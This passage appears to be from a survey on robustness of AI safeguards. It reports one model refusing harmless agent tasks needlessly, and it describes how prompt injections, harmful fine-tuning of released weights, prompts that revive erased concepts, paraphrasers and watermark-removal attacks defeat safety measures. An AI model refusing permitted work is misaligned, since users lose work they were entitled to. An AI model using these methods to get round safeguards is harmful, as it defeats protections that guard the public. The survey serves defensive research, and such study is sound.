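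All three companies have since reported further progress in 2026 posts, including Google's October announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's October announcement of GPT-6.1 Terra. Chen and colleagues cite these posts but warn against concluding that the problem is solved. They found that some of the apparent security comes from models refusing harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 resisted every fixed attack on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and all but 2.2% on DTaP. But it completed only 70.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to needless refusals. AgentDyn has only 60 such tasks, so the gap is eight tasks.

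None of the three companies relies on training alone. Anthropic calls even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk, since an agent may read thousands of pages and an attacker can put the same text on many of them. OpenAI says prompt injection, like fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Adversarial training makes an injection less likely to work, but it gives no guarantee against attacks the search didn't find, and it doesn't limit the damage when one succeeds. To limit the damage, Atlas asks the user to confirm before it makes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of any account the task doesn't need, so that an injection can't, for example, make it send money from the user's bank.

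## Protecting released model weights against harmful fine-tuning

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights (its parameters), so anyone who can adjust them again can undo it. An attacker who downloads a model can fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the additional risks of openly released models.

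Attackers don't always need the weights to fine-tune a model. Some companies offer a fine-tuning service that trains a private copy of their model on examples a customer uploads. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training through OpenAI's service.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can restrict the training or repair the model afterwards. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that a developer who publishes the weights cannot control later fine-tuning, and so has to build in any resistance before release.

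### The attacker's move as a change to the weights

The earlier min-max formula for changed weights needs one more term, because the developer also wants the original model to be useful:

min over θ of { max over v in S of L_safe(θ + v) + λ · L_use(θ) }

where v is again the attacker's change to the weights θ, L_safe is large when the altered model is dangerous, L_use is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets the balance between them.

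If S is a set of training runs instead of all changes up to some length ρ, the weights after a run, written attack(θ), replace θ + v. S needs a limit in both cases. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker won't use a large fraction of the computation used for pretraining, because an attacker with that much computation could train an unprotected model from scratch.

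### Vaccine and Booster

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the vectors that each layer of a model produces for the examples used in its safety training. Their method lets the attacker shift those vectors directly, as a stand-in for changing the weights. The inner problem is to find the shifts, with a combined length of at most ρ, that most increase the loss on safe answers. If the loss is treated as linear, the shift at layer l is

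ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's vectors and ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients together. With two layers, gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ = 2, the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6.

One pass through the model finds the shifts, and another updates the weights with those shifts applied. The extra pass nearly doubled the time per step on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only some layers to save memory, although Huang and colleagues had measured a memory increase of only about 0.1 gigabytes.

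In the main test, a user fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, which were mostly film reviews but included 10% harmful examples. The harmful score, the share of answers to harmful instructions that an automated classifier judged unsafe, was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary safety training. Most of that difference appeared even without the harmful examples, with scores of 42.4% and 48.6% after fine-tuning on reviews alone.

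Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, uses examples of harmful answers as well as safe ones. It minimizes

f(θ) + λ · [ h(θ) − h(θ − α·∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖) ]

where f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful ones, and α is the length of a simulated step of harmful training. The bracket measures how much that step would help the attacker. For small α, the step is close to the most damaging change of its length, and the bracket is roughly α‖∇h‖. Booster therefore flattens the harmful loss, so that each step of harmful training achieves less.

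An exact update would need second derivatives. Booster leaves them out but still computes three ordinary gradients per update, which lengthened safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours. The table shows harmful scores when 10% of the user's examples were harmful.

| User's examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
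| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

The model still learned the film-review task, with at least 92% accuracy. But the attacker could overcome much of the protection by supplying more data. Booster was also sensitive to its settings. With 1,000 examples, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%. Both methods were designed for fine-tuning services, where the company controls the training settings, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the settings and train for as long as they like.

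### Making unlearning harder to reverse

Unlearning is meant to suppress a model's dangerous knowledge, so that the model can't give a useful answer even if it stops refusing. Training lowers both a "forget" loss ℓ_f, which is small when the model does badly on the dangerous material, and a "retain" loss ℓ_r on ordinary text. But fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of the dangerous material can restore much of the knowledge.

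Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, defend against this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that other researchers had developed to help models do well on new data. The problem becomes

min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ) }

If we again treat the loss as linear, the worst change is δ* = ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖, and the worst-case forget loss is about ℓ_f + ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖. The second term is the same kind of penalty as Booster's. Each update needs three gradients instead of two.

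Fan and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They added SAM to NPO, an unlearning method. The table shows accuracy after relearning, so lower is better for the defender. Random guessing gives 25%.

| Relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
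| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test only from 44% to 42%. It clearly slowed relearning, but a very small attack of 60 examples still recovered most of the removed knowledge.

The uncertainty set is tiny compared with real fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues set its radius, ρ, to 0.01, which is about 0.0000001 per weight when spread evenly over 7 billion weights. A single step of Adam, a standard training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.00002 can move every weight by about that rate, for a total distance of about 1.7, more than 160 times the radius. Any protection against real attacks therefore depends on the loss staying flat well outside the set used in training. Enlarging the set is difficult because perturbations at ρ = 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026)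 has since applied the same approach to models that handle images as well as text.

### Simulating the attack inside training

Tamirisa and colleagues train against whole fine-tuning runs instead of small shifts. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model in which an unlearning step has already suppressed the dangerous knowledge. It then repeats the following round, 750 times in the main experiments:

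1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along this run, measure how well the safeguard is holding on separate examples, and compute the gradient of that loss.
3. Combine these gradients with one that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and use the result to update the original weights.
4. Discard the copy.

Tracing how each original weight affects the end of a 64-step run would take far too much computation, so TAR treats the difference between the fine-tuned copy and the original as fixed, much as adversarial training for images holds the altered image fixed. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the shortcut here, because the simulated attacker minimizes its own training loss instead of maximizing the defender's loss. TAR also averages over sampled attacks rather than looking for the worst one.

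When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. Rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, worked better and kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

The 750 rounds contain 48,000 simulated attack steps, and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took eight A100 graphics processors. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model's accuracy averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for an earlier unlearning method. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9%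 of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

TAR's protection depended on which attacks it simulated during training. One type of attack, which fine-tuned the model first on harmless text and then on dangerous text, raised accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added this type to the training, accuracy under the attack reached only 29.7%.

### The re-evaluation and the reply

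In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, but not Vaccine, Booster or sharpness-aware unlearning. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal vectors for harmful requests into noise.

They first repeated three of TAR's own test attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered an accuracy of about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model. The average result is a poor measure of security because an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best model.

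Small changes to the training software or settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues found that TAR caused extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which probably damaged the attacked model. Ordinary measures to stabilize training largely prevented this. Fine-tuning on harmless text also recovered much of the dangerous knowledge, which suggests that TAR had hidden it rather than removed it. An early version of the model answered over 45% of the questions correctly when they were simply put in a chat format. A later version corrected this but was too cautious about harmless biology.

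Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They traced the chat-format problem to dangerous material in their ordinary training data and retrained the models. They also found that a software library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, TAR consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but results varied at 1,000. The original paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. The TAR results above are the corrected ones. The narrower claim is consistent with the re-evaluation, which used 1,000-step attacks, but an attacker can continue past step 500.

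### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. This isn't robust optimization, because the training doesn't search for a worst case. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In the full pipeline, a keyword list flags suspicious documents and a small classifier selects which of them to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

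The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found this was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after pretraining. One of these, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly failed even when they fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text. They left out TAR because it required a lot of computation and was delicate, so there is no direct comparison between filtering and training against simulated attacks.

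The difference likely arises because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, whereas fine-tuning an unlearned model can revive knowledge it still contains. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model, and it probably does little about harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing abusive messages.

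### Results from 2026

Defences added after pretraining have done poorly in broader tests. *TamperBench* applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and found that the defences built in before release largely failed. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers may not need fine-tuning. Simpler, well-known methods raised attack success rates against protected models, including ones trained with TAR, from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

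The robust-optimization methods described here can make fine-tuning attacks slower or less reliable, but none has been shown to stop a determined attacker who holds the weights. The main experiments on these methods used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. Outsiders know little about how well those larger models would resist harmful fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have a published pre-release test of harmful fine-tuning.

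## Hardening image generators, and the detectors and watermarks for generated content

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors, which guide the network that predicts the noise to remove. In the models below, this network is a U-Net.

Image generators learn from pictures collected across the web, so they can produce pornography or imitate an artist's style. A filter on the finished pictures helps only while the company runs the model, because anyone who downloads the model can switch the filter off. Concept removal, the image counterpart of unlearning in language models, instead changes the model's parameters so that it no longer produces the unwanted content.

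### Removing a concept, and how it comes back

A widely used method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs only the name of the concept, c. Write e₀(c) for the noise that the original model predicts when the prompt is c, and e₀(∅) for its prediction with an empty prompt. The difference between them is the push that the prompt gives to the picture. ESD trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for c becomes

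target = e₀(∅) − η · [e₀(c) − e₀(∅)]

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one value in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". With η = 1 the target is −0.1, so the prompt now pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as it used to push towards it.

This training covers only the model's response to one word, so the model may still be able to draw the subject. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* reports that such methods deactivate the internal values related to the concept, but that an attack can reactivate them. An attacker can do this by searching for a prompt c′ that makes the altered model predict the same noise that the original model predicted for c.

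Some attacks search over real text. UnlearnDiffAtk uses gradients to change a few tokens of the prompt, and Ring-A-Bell finds prompts without access to the image model's gradients. A third attack, CCE, learns a new vector from pictures of the concept and inserts it into the prompt as if it were a word. CCE has far more freedom because its vector doesn't have to match any real token, but the attacker needs direct access to the model, not just a website that accepts typed prompts.

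### A search inside the removal procedure

RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO all add an inner problem to concept removal. They report image quality as FID, a distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real photographs, so lower is better. FID depends on which images a study generates and how many, so values from different studies aren't comparable.

In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) use PGD to find the change δ to the concept's own vectors that best brings the concept back, changing each number by at most 0.1. They then train the U-Net to give ESD's target when it receives c + δ. Earlier attacks had to optimize over many denoising steps, but Kim and colleagues found that a search at a single step could restore the concept. This search takes little enough computation to repeat before every update.

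The target must still come from the unaltered concept. When Kim and colleagues also used the altered vectors for the target, FID was 33.12 instead of 25.16. SecPO similarly keeps the attack out of its reference model.

The table compares ESD with RACE under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Concept removed | Attack success, ESD | Attack success, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
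| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |

RACE barely helps with violence and illegal acts, perhaps because they vary so much in appearance, and a small ball around one word's vectors leaves out most ways of describing them. It also damages neighbouring concepts. After Kim and colleagues used RACE to remove parachutes, a classifier recognized the model's pictures of other objects 41% of the time, compared with 57% for ESD. Adding a penalty on parameter changes barely improved the FID for nudity, to 24.42, and attack success rose back to 62%.

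Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the choice of component matters as much as the search. Their method, AdvUnlearn, optimizes a vector placed in front of the prompt for 30 steps, then updates the model to resist it. To preserve image quality, it also trains the model to behave like the original on 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" some everyday object. They tried these parts separately on nudity, again with UnlearnDiffAtk as the test:

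| Training | Component trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with search | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| ESD with search and harmless prompts | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, 30-step search | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| AdvUnlearn, one-step search | Text encoder | 28.87% | 19.92 |

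On the U-Net, the harmless prompts restored image quality but removed most of the robustness. Training the text encoder avoided this trade-off. Plain ESD on the text encoder had the lowest attack success rate in the table, 3.52%, but it left the model producing very poor images.

Each update took 79 seconds with the 30-step search and 12 seconds with the one-step search. On one graphics processor, a run of 1,000 updates takes about 22 hours with 30 steps and 3.4 hours with one.

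A developer can also move the trained text encoder into another model without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the version the encoder came from, this cut attack success from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a less similar model, attack success fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%. However, an attacker who has downloaded the model can undo the defence completely by putting the original text encoder back, because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged.

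### STEREO and the embedding attack

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, use the search to collect attacks instead of to train the final model. The procedure has two stages:

1. Remove the concept from the U-Net, learn a new vector that brings it back, remove that too, and repeat. Store the vectors.
2. Return to the original model and remove the concept once, pushing away from all the stored attacks together.

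The first stage alone ruins image quality, with an FID of 50.32. The second stage preserves quality by using 200 "anchor" prompts that place the concept in ordinary surroundings. For example, moving towards "parachute in the sky" and away from "parachute" leaves the sky.

Srivatsan and colleagues tested several methods on 95 prompts for nudity. The last column gives training time on one graphics processor.

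| Method | Component trained | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 | – |
| ESD | U-Net | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 | 41 |
| RACE | U-Net | 30.68% | 11.57% | 83.15% | 20.28 | 113 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 | 147 |
| STEREO | U-Net | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 42 |

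The time given for AdvUnlearn is for its one-step version. AdvUnlearn did about as well as STEREO against attacks written in real text, so a company that only accepts typed prompts would have little reason to prefer either on these results. The two differ much more under CCE. RECE calculates new parameters with a formula in 23 seconds. CCE succeeded against it 46.31% of the time, less often than against RACE or AdvUnlearn, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 53.08% of the time.

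A model hardened against one attack can still be vulnerable to another. After Van Gogh's style was removed, the CCE attack succeeded 28.0% of the time against plain ESD, 51.8% against AdvUnlearn and 95.6% against RACE. The rate for RACE was higher than the original model's 68.0%, even though RACE had almost stopped UnlearnDiffAtk on the same style. STEREO had the lowest rate, 17.0%.

The anchor prompts and the search both contribute to STEREO's result. With the second stage but no stored attacks, CCE succeeded 46.31% of the time on nudity. One stored attack lowered this to 8.42%, and a second lowered it to 4.21%. With two stored attacks but only one anchor prompt, CCE succeeded 41.05% of the time.

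STEREO's training search and CCE both learn a vector from pictures of the concept. Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for the two, but STEREO's best result is still against the kind of attack it trained on. The 4.21% represents four of 95 prompts, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 10%. Measured rates also vary widely between studies. For the tench, a freshwater fish, Zhang and colleagues report that CCE succeeded 24% of the time against AdvUnlearn, while Srivatsan and colleagues measured 91%.

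### Newer removal methods

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the loss of image quality. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that CCE still defeats AdvUnlearn and RACE, and that STEREO resists it with some loss of quality. *SuMa* focuses on narrow concepts, which are hard to remove without damaging similar ones. To remove garbage trucks, for example, it maps the whole group of vectors that produce them onto a group for something close, such as semi-trailer trucks, instead of pushing the model away from garbage trucks in general. It reports an attack success rate comparable to STEREO's, with a better balance between removal and quality.

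*AEGIS* (Li et al., 2026) compares the directions of two updates, one that removes a concept and one that preserves image quality, and drops any part of the preserving update that would undo the removal. For example, if the removal update moves two parameters by (1, 0) and the preserving update moves them by (−1, 2), the method drops the −1 and keeps (0, 2). It does not use a collection of harmless prompts, which can bias the model or accidentally teach it the concept again. Li et al. report much lower attack success than earlier methods, with equal or better image quality.

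Even without an optimized attack, a prompt's wording can get past these defences. *TRCE* (2025) notes that existing methods struggle with metaphorical prompts, which imply the unwanted content without naming it. Searching for a vector near the word "nudity" doesn't cover such prompts.

The same kind of search can remove individual pictures that a model has memorized from its training data. *Finding DoRI* (2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model against optimized text embeddings that reproduce those pictures. Under a 50-step search, compared with 25 steps in training, the memorization rate fell from 100% to 51% after one pass through the data and to 10% after 40 passes. FID rose only from 14.44 to 15.56.

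The main tests of RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, and these results don't show how well the methods would work on them. The attacks in these tests changed only the prompt or its vectors, but someone with the model's parameters could fine-tune it on pictures of the removed concept, as attackers do with language models.

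### Training the generator to withstand corrupted images

An attacker can also tamper with the images a generator learns from. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained a diffusion model on data that included adversarial images, which are made to fool a classifier. The model generated new adversarial images in proportion to their share of the training data. A developer who unknowingly collects such data could therefore build a tool that produces adversarial images without further work by the attacker.

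The formula of Mądry and colleagues requires a label, which a diffusion model doesn't have. Its training adds known noise to a picture and penalizes the squared error in the model's estimate of that noise. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) therefore keeps the min-max form but allows any loss that depends on the input and the parameters, including this squared error.

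This still leaves open what the network should output at x + δ. Maria Rosaria Briglia and colleagues argued in 2025 that when an attacker changes the input, a denoising network's output should change along with it (equivariance), whereas a classifier's output should stay the same (invariance).

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the training program adds noise of 30, which gives 130. The network should predict 30, so that subtracting its prediction gives 100. An attacker now adds 5. If the network still predicts 30, as a rule of invariance would require, the result is 105 and the attacker's change stays in the picture. The network has to predict 35 to recover 100. (Real diffusion models also rescale the picture at each step, which doesn't affect the argument.)

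A generator is robust if its pictures still follow the distribution of clean data even when something has disturbed its training images or its denoising steps. A generator has no single correct output, so researchers can't report robust accuracy and instead compare whole collections of pictures. These comparisons average over many pictures, so they can miss rare failures. FID, for example, would hardly change if a hidden trigger affected one picture in a thousand.

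Briglia and colleagues add random or adversarial noise during ordinary diffusion training, which makes the network's predictions change more smoothly from one input to the next. They report better results with noisy and corrupted training data, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces and bedrooms. But smoothing, like trimming, probably loses legitimate but rare examples.

### Detectors that train against a paraphraser

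A text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. The obvious way to evade it is to have another language model reword the passage. RADAR, which Xiaomeng Hu, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho proposed in 2023, trains the detector and a paraphraser against each other.

Write D for the probability that the detector gives to human authorship. The paraphraser rewords machine-written passages and receives D as its reward, so reinforcement learning makes it better at passing for a person. The detector then learns from human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases, by minimizing

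−log D(human) − λ · [ log(1 − D(machine)) + log(1 − D(paraphrase)) ]

If a paraphrase raises D from 0.1 to 0.7, the detector's loss on that passage rises from 0.11 to 1.20, and the next updates give that passage more weight. The loss term for human text penalizes the detector for labelling everything machine-written.

The uncertainty set here is defined by what the current paraphraser can write, not by an ε, so it leaves out attacks that this paraphraser never produces. In a further test with a paraphraser based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which RADAR had not trained against, RADAR did better than the detectors it was compared with.

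A broader test was less encouraging. In 2024 Liam Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a collection of more than six million generated texts with 11 kinds of deliberate alteration, and ran 12 detectors on it, including RADAR. They found current detectors easy to fool. Deliberate alterations caused errors, as did text from unfamiliar language models and routine generation settings such as a penalty on repeated words.

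False alarms limit how sensitive a developer can make a detector. Suppose 50 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the human-written ones. It flags 45 machine-written essays and about 10 human-written ones, so more than one in six flagged essays is a false alarm. Training against more humanlike paraphrases could raise that share if it makes the detector flag more ordinary human writing.

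### Recommended but not tested

Broad proposals for trustworthy AI often recommend adversarial training without testing it. In *Trustworthy AI-Generative Content for Intelligent Network Service*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) present TrustGAIN, a framework for running generative models in future communication networks. They list adversarial training, data cleaning and model monitoring as the main defences against adversarial attacks and poisoned data, but they test none of these in their experiment.

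Li and colleagues tested SAD, which uses sentiment to detect machine-generated text. SAD rewrites a passage in a more neutral tone and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to measure the emotional intensity before and after. The idea is that language models write more evenly than people, so their text should change less. On news articles, program code and reviews, SAD had the highest average detection score, 75.5. With 10% paraphrasing, the score appears to have fallen to 68.8.

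The experiment's only attack is that light paraphrasing, which was not designed to defeat SAD. An attacker who knew the method could ask the language model for a more emotional text. The test also measures something different from the stated goal of finding unsafe content. In the news data, for example, the two classes are 500 generated articles and 500 real ones, so a detector can score well by recognizing machine writing, whether or not the article is true. The experiment gives no evidence about adversarial training for the detector or the generative service it is meant to protect.

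### Watermarks and the distortions left out of training

The owner of a generator can avoid guessing from style by hiding a signal in everything the generator produces. HiDDeN, a 2018 method by Jiren Zhu and colleagues, trains two networks together for this purpose. An encoder hides a short message in a picture with as little visible change as possible, and a decoder reads it back. Between them, the training program distorts the picture:

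min over encoder and decoder of the average of { visible change + λ · (errors in the message after distortion T) }

The distortions included cropping, blurring, JPEG compression and restoring some of the original pixels. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient, so HiDDeN trained on smooth approximations of it and tested on real JPEG files. Training with a distortion made the message much more likely to survive it, while networks trained without any distortion usually lost the message.

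HiDDeN draws the details of each distortion at random, so it minimizes average error rather than worst-case error. In 2020 Xiyang Luo and colleagues came closer to robust optimization by replacing the fixed list of distortions with a network that learns to produce damaging ones. They reported that their method did better than training on a fixed list when both were tested on unseen distortions.

Attackers can defeat a watermark by corrupting only part of its message. Suppose the message has 30 bits and the decoder reports a watermark when at least 24 are correct. A picture without a watermark matches that many by chance only about 0.07% of the time, so false alarms are rare. But if an attacker alters a watermarked picture so that the decoder gets seven bits wrong, the watermark is no longer detected.

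Generative models have made watermarks easier to remove. In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures, then used an image generator or similar program to remove the noise. This keeps the visible content but not the faint pattern that carries the watermark's message. The method removed 93–99% of watermarks made by RivaGAN, whose training had included an adversary that tried to remove them, while ordinary distortions removed at most 3%.

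Zhao and colleagues suggested that a watermark might survive if it changed the content or layout of a picture instead of its fine detail. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published UnMarker, an attack that works against both kinds of watermark without access to the decoder. UnMarker reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant watermark they tested to 43%.
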